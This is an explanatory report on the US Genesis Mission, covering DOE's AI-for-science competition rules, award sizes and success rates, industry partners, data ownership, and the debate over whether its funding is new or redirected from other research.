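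Companies have a large role but no formal vote. In December 2025 DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, IBM (Gil's former employer), Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. Almost all were technology companies, and none was a university. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes the agreements as memorandums of understanding, which usually record an intention to cooperate and don't oblige anyone to deliver anything. Some of the organizations already had projects with DOE, while others had only expressed interest.

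The Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to organize this cooperation. Companies, universities, nonprofits and philanthropies can join. The department chose TechWerx, an intermediary run by the research organization RTI International, to administer the consortium. Wilkinson reports that it grew from about 40 members in July to around 70 in November. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) reports that members intend to contribute computing power, expertise or AI tokens, the units companies use to measure how much their models are used.

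The consortium matches members with partners and helps them respond to funding opportunities. It also has working groups on AI models, data standards, computing, robotics and training. Its tasks don't include choosing the national challenges, so companies are more likely to influence the mission through practical decisions, such as which models researchers find on the platform and which data formats become standard. DOE seems aware of the risk of depending on one supplier, since it requires anything the companies make for the mission to work with different kinds of hardware and software.

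### Data, security and ownership

The platform would hold, or connect to, open scientific data, companies' private data, medical records and information on nuclear weapons. The order makes DOE responsible for securing this data. DOE must vet users and set "uniform and stringent" rules for outsiders' access to data and models, including requirements to comply with privacy, classification and export-control laws. Unlike the challenges, these tasks have no deadlines.

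Much of this was unfinished in March 2026, when DOE experts were still working on a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. For medical data, the agencies propose methods that avoid putting all the data in one place. For the childhood cancer challenge, they would use federated learning, in which each hospital or database trains a model on its own records and shares what the model has learned rather than the records. This suits rare cancers because no single hospital has many cases.

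Ownership may be harder to settle. Suppose a company's AI agent, using government data on a DOE computer, designs a useful material that a university's robotic laboratory then makes. The company, the university and the government could all have a claim to it. The order requires DOE to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions that come from AI-directed experiments, but it leaves the terms to DOE. In March the models consortium was still developing standard language for its agreements with companies.

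### The argument over central direction

Gil thinks that connecting these resources will change science as a whole. In February 2026 he said, "For the first time ever we can imagine an internet of science," and predicted that research could become a hundred times faster (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). In an interview, he compared AI and quantum computers to the telescope and the microscope, as instruments for understanding very complex things (Nuwer, *Darío Gil*, 2026).

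DOE's more practical argument is that no agency has everything it needs. For example, HHS has health records, while the supercomputers are at DOE. Spears adds that a shared platform saves researchers from each building their own AI systems and "levels the playing field" between institutions. That could matter a good deal to a small university that can't afford much computing.

These are good arguments for sharing computers and data, but weaker ones for choosing the problems in Washington. In Gil's own comparison, the government paid for much of the early internet without deciding what people would use it for. DOE could similarly open the platform to any scientist with a good proposal, whether or not it fits one of the 33 challenges. But someone has to decide which datasets to clean up first and who gets time on the supercomputers, and a list of priorities helps. Some problems, such as the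 chronic disease challenge, also need several agencies to agree on a goal before they can combine their data.

The administration wants the mission to reach beyond the challenges. Ethan Klein, the U.S. chief technology officer, told reporters at the July summit that eventually "any federally funded researcher will have AI in the loop". That would extend the mission to investigator-initiated grants at NSF and NIH, although scientists could still choose their own topics.

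Central direction also makes it more important that DOE gets good outside advice, and some of its former advisers doubt that it does. Until 2025, DOE's Office of Science had six advisory committees for separate fields, such as high-energy physics. DOE replaced them with one committee of 22 members. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise*, reported in October that former advisers think the new committee lacks the expertise to write rigorous long-range plans, which help a field decide what to build and study. The subcommittees that write the reports have only six to eight members each.

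Only eight of the new committee's 22 members served on the old committees, and none came from those for nuclear science or for biological and environmental research. The lack of members from the latter is a concern because several of the mission's challenges are in biology, though the new committee may well include other biologists. A single committee might be better than six separate ones at comparing priorities across fields. But it advises the Office of Science as a whole, and the executive order gives it no role in choosing the challenges, so DOE could ignore its objections to the list.

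## How does a Genesis award differ from an ordinary research grant?

DOE has turned its challenges into research projects mainly through one competition, which it opened on March 17, 2026. The topics are more restricted than for an ordinary NIH or NSF grant, scientists can't apply alone, and most awards last only nine months. DOE also decides much faster than NIH or NSF. Most of these features existed before the Genesis Mission, but DOE had not combined them on this scale.

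### The ordinary route

Suppose a university biologist wants to find out how an enzyme works. The biologist chooses the question and looks for an NIH institute or NSF program that covers the field. NIH has three deadlines a year for its standard grant, while many NSF programs accept proposals at any time. The research plan can be up to 12 pages at NIH and 15 at NSF. Writing it and preparing the budget and other documents typically takes weeks, but the biologist doesn't need a partner.

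At NIH, a few members of a panel of outside scientists read each application closely and give it preliminary scores. The panel usually discusses only about the better-scoring half. Its members then score each of these from 1 (best) to 9, and NIH averages the scores and multiplies by ten. An advisory council reviews the results before the NIH institute decides what to fund. At NSF, reviewers rate a proposal from poor to excellent on its intellectual merit and its likely benefits to society, and a program officer recommends whether to fund it.

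NSF aims to answer applicants within about six months. At NIH, a successful applicant often waits nine months or more for the money. The university receives the grant and is legally responsible for it, but the biologist runs the project and can usually change the experiments as results come in.

### Answering DOE's request

Applicants for a Genesis award had to choose from 21 topics in DOE's request for applications. Seventeen are based on the national challenges, and four cover the mission's general needs, such as better AI methods. Each topic has several focus areas, and an application for a small award had to fit exactly one focus area.

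Some focus areas were broad. The one on biomolecular science called for "fundamental principles connecting protein structure with function", which would suit the enzyme project well. Others had detailed requirements. Under a topic on modeling fluid flow, applicants had to name at least two uses in energy and confirm that they could get their data within 30 days. In every area, applicants had to explain why AI was more promising than other ways of solving the problem, which ruled out even good ideas that didn't need AI.

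The biologist also needed a partner from outside academia. DOE required teams for both its small Phase I awards and its much larger Phase II awards.

| | Ordinary NIH or NSF grant | Genesis Phase I | Genesis Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer a question the researcher chose | Test whether AI improves a way of doing research | Develop an approach that has already shown promise |
| Duration | Usually three to five years | Nine months | Three years |
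| Size | Varies widely | $500,000 to $750,000 in total | About $6 million to $15 million in total |
| Required partners | Usually none | From at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or nonprofits | At least one national laboratory and one company |

Two universities therefore couldn't apply for a Phase I award by themselves, but a university and a laboratory could. A partner didn't have to take DOE money as long as it made an intellectual contribution. DOE strongly encouraged Phase II teams to include a university or nonprofit but didn't require it.

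Each institution on a team had to provide a one-page letter of commitment, signed by someone with the authority to bind it legally. The letter described what the institution would do, and the actual agreement came later. With ordinary grants, a professor at another university can often just promise to help, but a Genesis team needed a letter from the university itself. DOE also accepted informal offers of help from people outside the team, but it limited those letters to two sentences and banned recommendations.

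The technical part of a Phase I application could be at most five pages long. DOE suggested using about a page for milestones and half a page for the measures it would later use to judge the project. Applicants had to disclose any use of AI beyond editing their own draft, and DOE warned that an AI-generated narrative might count as research misconduct.

Applicants had about six weeks, and DOE had amended the request three times by April 20. In March it discouraged teams from sending a single application through a lead institution and asked each partner to file its own copy. On April 17, 11 days before the deadline, it reversed this and "very strongly" encouraged single applications, though it still accepted separate copies without penalty. Three days later it moved the deadline from April 28 to May 1. In the slides for its *Informational Webinar* (2026), DOE warned that it was getting so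 much email that some questions might go unanswered.

### How large are the awards, and who holds the money?

Published figures for the maximum Phase II award differ, partly because DOE's first version was unclear. Its March summary put a Phase II award at three to five times a Phase I award, which would be at most $3.75 million. DOE had meant three to five times as much per year, and in April it added wording throughout to make that clear.

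The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) shows the calculation. A Phase I award provides $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, or about $667,000 to $1 million a year. Three times the lower annual figure is $2 million and five times the higher one is $5 million, for a total of $6 million to $15 million over three years. The listing on Grants.gov, the government's site for grant applications, gives a maximum of $16 million. Neither figure is a firm limit, since DOE also allowed budgets outside the range when appropriate.

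DOE prefers to make one agreement with the lead institution, which then pays its partners, but it pays the national laboratories directly under their existing contracts. For the other teams, DOE uses "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual rules for grants and contracts. Under one version, DOE pays a team only when it completes an agreed milestone. Under the other, DOE reimburses costs much as it would under an ordinary grant.

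A company must pay at least 20% of the cost of its research, and the Department of Energy (DOE) expects all the companies on a team together to receive no more than about 20% of the project's total budget. For demonstration projects, DOE requires every team, with or without a company, to get half of the total cost from outside the federal government.

About six months into a Phase I project, DOE holds a go/no-go review to decide whether the team can compete for Phase II. DOE expects to advance "only a small fraction" of teams, so most will have only the nine months of Phase I. That is long enough to train a model on existing data or automate an experiment that already works, but too short to take on a doctoral student or follow a surprising result very far. Phase I is therefore a poor substitute for an ordinary grant, though it could be a useful addition to one.

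### Review and selection

DOE told reviewers to give the most weight to scientific or technical merit, followed by methods and then the quality of the team. Commercial potential counted only for applied projects. NIH and NSF reviewers would find most of this familiar, but the main addition was a question about how well the project would achieve "AI advantage."

DOE let applicants propose their own measures of AI advantage, such as better predictions, faster experiments, or results that keep improving as a model gets more data. This flexibility makes sense in a competition that covers both particle physics and cement. But teams also help write the test they will face after six months, which gives them a reason to choose one they can pass.

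In its *Call for Reviewers*, the Department of Energy (DOE) invited experts in science, technology and AI to volunteer by May 18, but excluded lead and senior researchers on any application. NSF and NIH also let scientists volunteer, but their staff usually choose and recruit reviewers for each panel. DOE probably needed volunteers because the competition was so broad that many of its usual reviewers had applied.

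Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks 278 projects for the Genesis Mission* reports that, according to Energy Secretary Wright, more than 400 people at DOE and the national laboratories evaluated the applications. Wright may not have counted reviewers from elsewhere. If those 400 did all the reviewing and each application had three readers, each person would have read nearly 40 applications in less than three months. The laboratories were also competing for the awards, and the open call barred applicants from reviewing but not their colleagues, though DOE said it would choose reviewers without conflicts of interest.

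The reviewers only advised, and a DOE official made the selections. That official could also consider the department's priorities, the balance among its programs and whether enough computing power was available. Officials at NIH and NSF have similar discretion over ordinary grants.

DOE announced its selections on July 22, 127 days after it opened the competition and 82 days after the Phase I deadline. Those 82 days are less than half the time NSF allows itself, which is impressive given the number of applications. The announcement was still later than DOE had planned, since applicants had to write budgets for projects starting on July 1. The winners also didn't have their money yet, because selection only began a negotiation, which DOE could cancel for any reason. To save time, DOE had prepared standard agreements that it hoped teams would sign without changes.

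The program's speed may cause trouble for the winners. DOE's competition page lists December 17, 2026 as the deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II. That is less than five months after the selections, so unless DOE moves the date, teams will have to apply before their six-month reviews, with only early results.

### What were the odds?

In July, DOE chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate of about 5.5%. The consulting firm Everglade reports that the applications came from more than 800 institutions and that the response was about twice as large as for any earlier DOE request. In the years before 2025, NIH funded roughly one in five applications for research project grants, and NSF funded about one in four proposals. NIH's rate has probably fallen since, because in 2025 the agency began paying for more of its multi-year grants in full at the start, which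 leaves less money for new ones.

The 5.5% rate is rough because it isn't clear what DOE counted. Phase I had no preliminary round, so most of the 5,000 were probably full applications, though short ones. The total may also include the letters of intent that Phase II teams sent. The bigger problem is that some teams may have filed a separate copy for each partner, as DOE first asked. If DOE counted the copies, there were fewer than 5,000 distinct projects, and each had a better chance. Even if every team had filed twice, the rate would have been about 11%, still well below the usual rates at NIH and NSF.

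When the success rate is low, most of the time spent applying produces no award. If each application took one person a week, 5,000 of them would take nearly a century of work. The chance of long-term support is also much lower than 5.5%. If one in ten Phase I teams advanced to Phase II, only about one in 200 applications would lead to a three-year award by that route.

The 278 projects involve 342 institutions.

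| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only about 7% of the projects, while universities lead about 60%. DOE's rules probably explain much of this, since they gave universities a reason to partner with a company but limited how much DOE would pay the company. So far, the competition has brought companies into university research more than it has moved research out of universities.

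Sixteen of DOE's 17 national laboratories are taking part, some in many projects. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will lead 16 projects and join 26 more, according to an HPCwire headline listed in FYI's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. An institution could lead only one application in each focus area but could join any number of teams.

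### Prometheus and the October awards

The reactor project, Prometheus, accounts for about one-fifth of the total funding for the 278 projects, according to FYI. It was the only Phase II award DOE announced in July. Its $60 million equals 80 Phase I awards of the largest size and is four times DOE's upper estimate for a Phase II award.

Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, which has 32 partners, including Penn State and the Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia laboratories. According to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), the team aims to use AI, with human oversight, to halve both the time it takes to develop a reactor and the cost of running one. At the July summit, Wright predicted that AI would also halve the cost of building a plant.

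AI could plausibly save a lot of time on paperwork. An application to build a reactor can run to thousands of pages, and engineers have to keep the design documents consistent with one another. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, decides whether to license a commercial plant, and much of the cost of building one comes from labor, materials and delays on site. Software can help with scheduling and catching mistakes early. A full-size plant to test Wright's prediction would cost more than $60 million, so the first useful evidence will probably be about how long particular design and licensing tasks take.

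On October 8, the Department of Energy (DOE) announced 12 more Phase II projects worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each, and six more Phase I projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). DOE puts the first year's total at 297 projects. The July and October announcements add up to 296, so DOE presumably added one in between or counted one differently.

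Some of the new Phase II projects are close to industry. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will make a digital twin of SPARC, the experimental fusion machine it is building. Engineers can use this computer model to test ways of running the real machine. A team led by the University of California, Irvine will use AI to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

Other projects are basic research, so DOE's broader topics do leave room for curiosity-driven work. MIT leads one to speed up calculations in particle physics, and the University of California San Diego leads one to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for AI models to learn from. Universities lead at least half of the 12 projects, even though the rules didn't require Phase II teams to include a university.

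None of these 12 teams could have gone through Phase I, because DOE had selected the first Phase I projects less than three months earlier. DOE had let teams skip Phase I if they believed they had already met its goals. This was reasonable for groups with years of relevant work, but DOE therefore gave out its first large awards before it had tried its method for deciding who deserves one.

### Which parts are new?

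Government agencies chose research topics long before Genesis. OSRD did so with its weapons contracts during World War II, and NIH has long requested applications on particular subjects alongside its open competitions. Funding research in phases isn't new either. Since 1982, federal agencies have used the Small Business Innovation Research program to give small companies a Phase I award to test an idea and a larger Phase II award if it looks promising.

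Go/no-go reviews are standard at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military and often ends projects that miss their milestones. DARPA has also used other transaction agreements for decades. ARPA-E, a DOE agency modeled on DARPA, has managed energy projects in a similar way since 2009.

Large teams also predate Genesis. NSF has paid for engineering centers with industrial partners since the 1980s, and DOE has funded Energy Frontier Research Centers since 2009, many of which combine universities and national laboratories. The 20% and 50% shares that DOE asks companies to pay come from a 2005 energy law.

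The requirement to use AI is a bigger departure. DOE has funded AI research before, and its programs have often required a particular instrument or method. But in this competition, six DOE offices, covering subjects from nuclear waste to particle physics, all made using AI a condition of funding. This could speed up the adoption of a useful tool, but it could also lead scientists to add AI to projects that would work as well without it. The short deadlines make it harder for reviewers to spot those projects.

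DOE also expects teams to take part in planning across the mission and, when practical, to put their data and models on its platform so that other authorized users can find and reuse them. NIH and NSF often require researchers to share data, but they don't usually ask a small project to contribute to one common system. If the teams do this well, even a project that ends after nine months could leave something useful for others.

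For scientists who already work with DOE, Genesis is mostly a larger and faster version of programs they know, with an added requirement to use AI. It's a much bigger change for someone used to proposing their own question to NIH or NSF. But DOE's competition doesn't replace those grants, and the biologist with the enzyme can still apply for one. DOE plans a second competition with updated topics in fiscal year 2027. Like the first, it will depend on money from Congress.

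## How much money is involved, and is it new?

The White House has not published a breakdown of the $5 billion or said how many years it covers. The amounts officials have announced separately total less than $2 billion, most of it from the Defense Department. DOE has paid for its part of the mission mainly from its existing budget, and Congress has so far refused the largest sum the administration requested for it.

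### What is in the $5 billion?

In its July announcement, the White House gave no amount for any agency. The most detailed figures come from FYI, which reported what officials announced at the Genesis Mission summit that day.

| Agency | Amount announced | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal year 2027 |
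| DOE, for research awards | Over $250 million | Not stated |
| NASA | Over $100 million (an estimate) | The next few years |
| Total | Over $1.85 billion | |

If all of these amounts count toward the $5 billion, about $3.15 billion (63%) is still unexplained. Adding the $320 million in AI awards that DOE announced in December 2025 would reduce that to about $2.8 billion.

The Defense Department accounts for about four-fifths of the money in the table, while DOE, which leads the mission, accounts for only about 14%. The Defense Department's $1.3 billion was for a fiscal year that hadn't started, and Congress hadn't yet settled that year's budget. The department may also be counting programs it would have run anyway. Its research chief, Emil Michael, said in the White House announcement that it was "scaling investments across AI, quantum computing, and biotechnology", which could describe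 much of its ordinary research.

The shares of the $5 billion for NSF and for NIH, which calls its part the Bio Genesis Mission, have not been published. The White House described 18 of the mission's challenges and gave NIH's parent department a role in six and NSF a role in four. NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, said the agency "will continue advancing AI for science", which suggests that at least some of its contribution is existing work. Agencies may also have counted the value of data and facilities they already own, in which case part of the $5 billion is not actual spending.

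DOE offered about $293 million in its March competition. At $500,000 to $750,000 each, the 277 small awards it announced in July would cost between $139 million and $208 million. Prometheus, the reactor project, adds $60 million. The 12 large projects that DOE added in October cost another $159 million, bringing the first year's awards to between $358 million and $427 million, which is more than DOE offered in March. Large awards run for three years, so DOE may be counting on later budgets to pay for some of this.

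The $5 billion would be 2.5% of federal research and development spending if it were spent in one year, or about 0.8% a year if it were spread evenly over three. The $293 million competition is about 6% of the $5 billion and 0.15% of one year of that federal spending.

### What have companies and other partners pledged?

On the day of the summit, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium. This is probably separate from the $5 billion, since the White House described that sum as federal. Wilkinson reports that industry partners had committed a combined $2.5 billion by November.

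Much of this is in-kind support rather than cash. DOE listed computing credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, scientific expertise and research partnerships as well as direct funding, but didn't give an amount for each. Google's share, according to FYI, is $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens.

A credit lets a researcher use a company's computers or models without paying. For a team whose main expense is training a model, this may be nearly as good as a grant, but the team can't use it to hire a technician or buy a microscope. Companies probably value their credits at the prices they charge customers, so $40 million in credits may cost Google much less than $40 million to provide. The companies may also gain future customers, since scientists who build their software around one company's models could find it inconvenient to switch.

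It isn't entirely clear how much of the $800 million is private, either. The consortium's members include DOE's 17 national laboratories and five nuclear weapons sites, all funded by the government. DOE calls the money "partner support", which suggests it comes from the 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies that were also members in July. But the announcement doesn't list who pledged what.

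### How can an agency pay for a program without new money?

Congress appropriates money to DOE by office and program. The department usually has to consult the appropriations committees before it moves much money between programs, but officials have a lot of freedom to choose research topics within a program.

Suppose a program has $100 million for research, with $70 million committed to existing grants and $30 million left for new ones. Officials could put the Genesis name on grants they had already planned to make, which wouldn't change the research. Or they could offer $20 million of the $30 million through a Genesis competition. The program would still spend $100 million, but scientists whose work doesn't fit the Genesis topics would compete for $10 million instead of $30 million. Redirecting a fifth of the budget would cut the new grant money open to them by two-thirds.

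Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thinks that DOE has done both. In his public notes on the mission, he writes that DOE "recolored" $320 million as Genesis funding in December 2025. He lists some of what the package contained:

| Recipient | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| SciDAC | $79 million | A long-running program that pairs scientists with computing experts |
| American Science Cloud | $40 million | The system that connects the laboratories' computers and data |
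| Transformational AI Models Consortium | $30 million | The group that makes reusable AI software for the mission |
| DIII-D | $16 million | A fusion experiment in San Diego that has run since the 1980s |

SciDAC and DIII-D are much older than the Genesis Mission, and together they received $95 million, about 30% of the package. The cloud and the models consortium, both part of the mission's platform, received $70 million. Lockwood's list leaves out the other $155 million. AIP also found that the December awards seemed to mix new initiatives with programs DOE had already planned, since DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024.

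Lockwood believes instead that DOE took the $293 million from the research budgets of its program offices and is now making those offices compete to get it back. He describes this as his understanding and cites no budget document. But IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* also reports that most of the money for both rounds came from DOE's regular appropriations or from funds that the national laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. Laboratory scientists rely on those set-aside funds to try out ideas that no one in Washington has asked for, so using them for these rounds leaves less for that work.

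Some of the money for the Genesis Mission was new, although Congress provided it more than four months before the mission existed. IFP notes that it came from the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and another $115 million for NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency. Lockwood therefore goes too far when he suggests that DOE has committed no new resources.

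The two rounds total about $613 million. Even if DOE put the full $265 million from the 2025 law into them, at least $348 million, or 57%, had to come from elsewhere in its budget.

### Is DOE diverting research funds?

Scientists worried about this from the start. When DOE announced new offices for AI and fusion in November 2025, Adrian Cho of Science magazine wrote that the department might carve them out of its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. "We can't abandon the rest of science," a longtime DOE observer told him. Donovan, the former OSTP official, has since argued that DOE is paying for Genesis at the expense of its other programs.

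Congress gave DOE's Office of Science little additional money in fiscal year 2026. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the office received $8.4 billion, an increase of $160 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) gives $8.25 billion. The House Appropriations Committee calls the higher figure a "program level" rather than an appropriation, so it probably includes about $150 million from earlier laws. If so, the office's new money grew by only about $10 million, which is a cut after inflation. DOE therefore had no large increase to fund a Genesis competition.

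The $293 million is less than 4% of the Office of Science's budget, and some of it came from other DOE offices. But much of the office's budget goes to building and running large facilities. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the office's funding, has asked Congress to add $420 million for research and calls this a 16% increase, which implies a research budget of about $2.6 billion. If the whole $293 million came from the research budget, it would be about 11% of that budget and a larger share of the money for new grants. This may explain why some scientists feel that Genesis is taking over even though it is a small part of the office's total budget.

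DOE probably redirected money within its programs, judging by Lockwood's and IFP's accounts and the flat budget. Gil rejected the reports of diverted research funds in a November 2026 interview with Zhang. He may be right in a narrow sense, since DOE could follow all of Congress's instructions about how much each program gets and still change what the programs fund. Lockwood and IFP don't accuse DOE of breaking those instructions.

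### What has Congress agreed to pay for?

The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would have gone much further. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, about $1.1 billion less than in 2026. The administration also asked for $1.2 billion for the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the Genesis Mission and support the construction of AI supercomputers. The cut to the Office of Science would offset most of that money. Funding for all the programs under Gil would rise by only $116 million, to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

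Even the $1.2 billion would not have been a new appropriation. According to the Congressional Research Service, DOE planned to take it from unspent funds that Congress had provided for other purposes in the 2021 infrastructure law.

The proposed cuts fell heavily on research. Funding for biological and environmental research would have fallen by more than half, from $854 million to $396 million. AIP reports that DOE planned to stop funding research on the atmosphere and most other environmental systems, and to cut modeling of the Earth's systems by 76%. The remaining modeling would focus on AI and work with the Genesis Mission. Basic Energy Sciences, which covers much of DOE's chemistry and materials research, would have lost more than $500 million. The Energy Sciences Coalition put the total cut to the office's research at $890 million, or about a third.

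The administration also proposed to cut NSF by about $4.8 billion in the same year, nearly as much as the entire Genesis commitment. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator welcomed the DOE competition but worried that it came alongside such a large cut.

So far, Congress has not adopted the plan for DOE. In April, the House Appropriations Committee approved $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, about 3% more than in 2026, and left out the $1.2 billion. The committee's bill summary lists Genesis among several computing efforts that would get more support, but gives no amount for it. According to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026), the committee supported the mission but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs.

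The draft bills that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on November 12 contain the closest thing to a Genesis budget line. Wilkinson reports that the committee recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices, which is less than 40% of what the administration requested for the AI and quantum office. A ceiling limits what DOE can spend on Genesis but doesn't necessarily add money to the offices' budgets. It could even protect other research by limiting how much DOE can redirect to Genesis.

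Neither chamber's proposal is law. In early December, DOE was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap measure that expires on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding".

Congress may object more to the price than to the idea. IFP notes that both parties have long supported using AI at the national laboratories, and that the Biden administration proposed a similar program, which never got past the planning stage. But the federal deficit makes any new program harder to fund. Much of the White House's $5 billion is unexplained, so it may include the $1.2 billion request. If it does, both chambers have already rejected nearly a quarter of the commitment.

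### Is it comparable to Apollo or the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, and Apollo about $25 billion. Consumer prices have risen roughly 18-fold since 1945 and tenfold since the mid-1960s, which gives these approximate figures:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost in today's dollars | $36 billion | $250 billion | $5 billion committed |
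| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1% | 2% | 0.07%, if agencies spent it all in one year |

The Genesis commitment is about one-seventh of the total cost of the Manhattan Project and one-fiftieth of Apollo's. Adding the $2.5 billion from industry doesn't change these ratios much. The federal government now spends about $7 trillion a year, so a program with Apollo's peak share of federal spending would get around $140 billion a year. Even if Congress had given the AI and quantum office $1.2 billion every year for a decade, the total would have been only a third of the Manhattan Project's cost.

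The administration's comparisons aren't all about money. In the executive order, Trump compared the mission's "urgency and ambition" with the Manhattan Project's, and AIP reports that Energy Secretary Wright was thinking of how both projects drew on the country's best minds and industries. Kratsios's claim that the mission is the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo is easier to test. It could be true if he was counting all the supercomputers, laboratories and data the mission might use. But the government had already paid for most of those, and scientists were using them before the mission began.

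If Kratsios meant spending, the claim is hard to defend. Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's 2020 program to develop COVID-19 vaccines, started with about $10 billion, twice the Genesis commitment. Much of that paid for manufacturing and buying doses rather than research, but Apollo's budget also went largely to building hardware.

IFP also notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission started with 26. The mission now has 33 challenges, so the $5 billion averages about $150 million each.

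## What would the White House report change, and what force does it have?

In *Science: A New Golden Age*, Kratsios urges the government to "fully fund and expand" the Genesis Mission, but he doesn't say what that would cost. The mission takes up about three of the report's 70 or so pages. Much of the rest covers how agencies choose and fund all kinds of research, so it could affect many more scientists than the mission does. The report is only advice. Kratsios and OMB director Russell Vought also signed the attached budget memorandum (the FY2028 memo), which has more force but leaves agencies a lot of discretion.

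### What does Kratsios want to change?

Kratsios sets four goals for the government: to put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions", to change how it awards research money, to set national goals and rebuild the industries needed to reach them, and to prepare research for AI.

He uses "legacy institutions" mostly to mean universities. He thinks they take too much of researchers' grants for overhead, and that agencies such as NSF keep funding them partly out of habit. But he calls universities essential for training scientists and pursuing fundamental questions. He mainly objects that agencies fund too little besides universities.

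Favoring individuals would often mean judging the person rather than the project, though the funding could still go through a university. Kratsios holds up the NIH Director's Pioneer Award as a model, and that five-year award goes through the recipient's institution. For students, he wants more fellowships like NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, which provides three years of support that a student can take to another university.

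The memo lists six missions as national goals: Genesis, a quantum computer for scientific research, commercial fusion power by the mid-2030s, a return to the Moon by 2028, general-purpose robots, and next-generation semiconductors. Kratsios and Vought also want agencies to shift money toward the physical sciences, computer science and engineering. Their list of priority fields omits climate science and the social sciences, which may matter more to people in those fields than any new kind of grant.

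Kratsios wants AI to do more than speed up research. He worries that it will produce plausible but false results faster than scientists can check them, so he wants the government to build automated systems that rerun analyses and test published claims. He also imagines AI agents that bid for research bounties and hire robotic laboratories to run their experiments. Such a system would overhaul science, but he acknowledges that no mature version exists, and the memo doesn't ask agencies to build one.

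### How would the new kinds of funding work?

Most of the funding devices in the report already exist somewhere in the government.

| Device | Existing federal examples | What the memo asks of agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Long grants | NIH's Pioneer Award, the Defense Department's Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship | Propose more, ideally for five years or longer and fully funded at the start |
| Fast grants | NSF's EAGER and RAPID awards | Consider more, with decisions in under a month |
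| Golden tickets | An NSF pilot | Study and pilot them |
| Regranting | None cited | Study and pilot it |
| Prizes | DARPA and DOE competitions | Hold more, aiming for $3 of private money per federal dollar |
| New research organizations | NSF's X-Labs, DARPA and similar agencies | Consider these models and try others |
| Metascience units | An NIH office, experiments at NSF | Assess whether to set them up |

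A long grant gives a scientist time for work that may produce nothing publishable for years. If the agency sets aside all the money in the first year, a budget cut in the third year is less of a threat. But Kratsios and Vought also want periodic reviews, after which an agency could withdraw the money, so the scientist would still have to show some progress.

Paying in full at the start also causes a temporary shortage of new grants. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on five-year grants that each cost $1 million a year. It can support 100 scientists at a time and start 20 new grants each year. If it switches to full funding, each new grant costs $5 million at once. The 80 older grants still cost $80 million that year, which leaves enough for only four new ones. The number of new grants would return to 20 by the fifth year, but the agency would make 40 fewer grants in the meantime.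 NIH's move toward full funding has probably had this effect since 2025.

Fast grants are for small or urgent projects. Applicants write only a few pages, and NSF can decide on its RAPID and EAGER awards without an outside panel. RAPID covers time-sensitive work, such as collecting data after an earthquake, while EAGER supports risky early ideas. Kratsios thinks NSF underuses these awards and often takes too long to decide on them. He points to a private program that made decisions in 48 hours on applications that took half an hour to write.

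Golden tickets address a weakness of review panels, which tend to favor proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose three reviewers each give one proposal 7 out of 10, and give another 10, 5 and 3. The first would normally win because its average is 7 and the second's is 6. With a golden ticket, the reviewer who gave the second proposal a 10 could get it funded anyway. A reviewer could also use the ticket to help a friend, so golden tickets need strict conflict-of-interest rules. The memo's version is weaker because it only lets a reviewer recommend the proposal.

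With regranting, an agency gives money to scientists who pass it on to others. For example, it might give 1,000 scientists $50,000 each to award to someone outside their own institution. A scientist who knows a field well might spot a promising newcomer before a review panel would.

Kratsios also mentions quadratic funding, which rewards projects with many supporters. In the standard formula, a project gets the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A hundred people who give $1 each would bring it $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would bring it $100. Kratsios concedes there isn't yet evidence that this works for science.

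Prizes pay for results rather than effort. They work best when the goal is clear but nobody knows how to reach it, as with DARPA's competition for driverless vehicles. Losing teams get nothing, so researchers need other funding to enter. Kratsios accepts that prizes are a poor fit for open-ended research.

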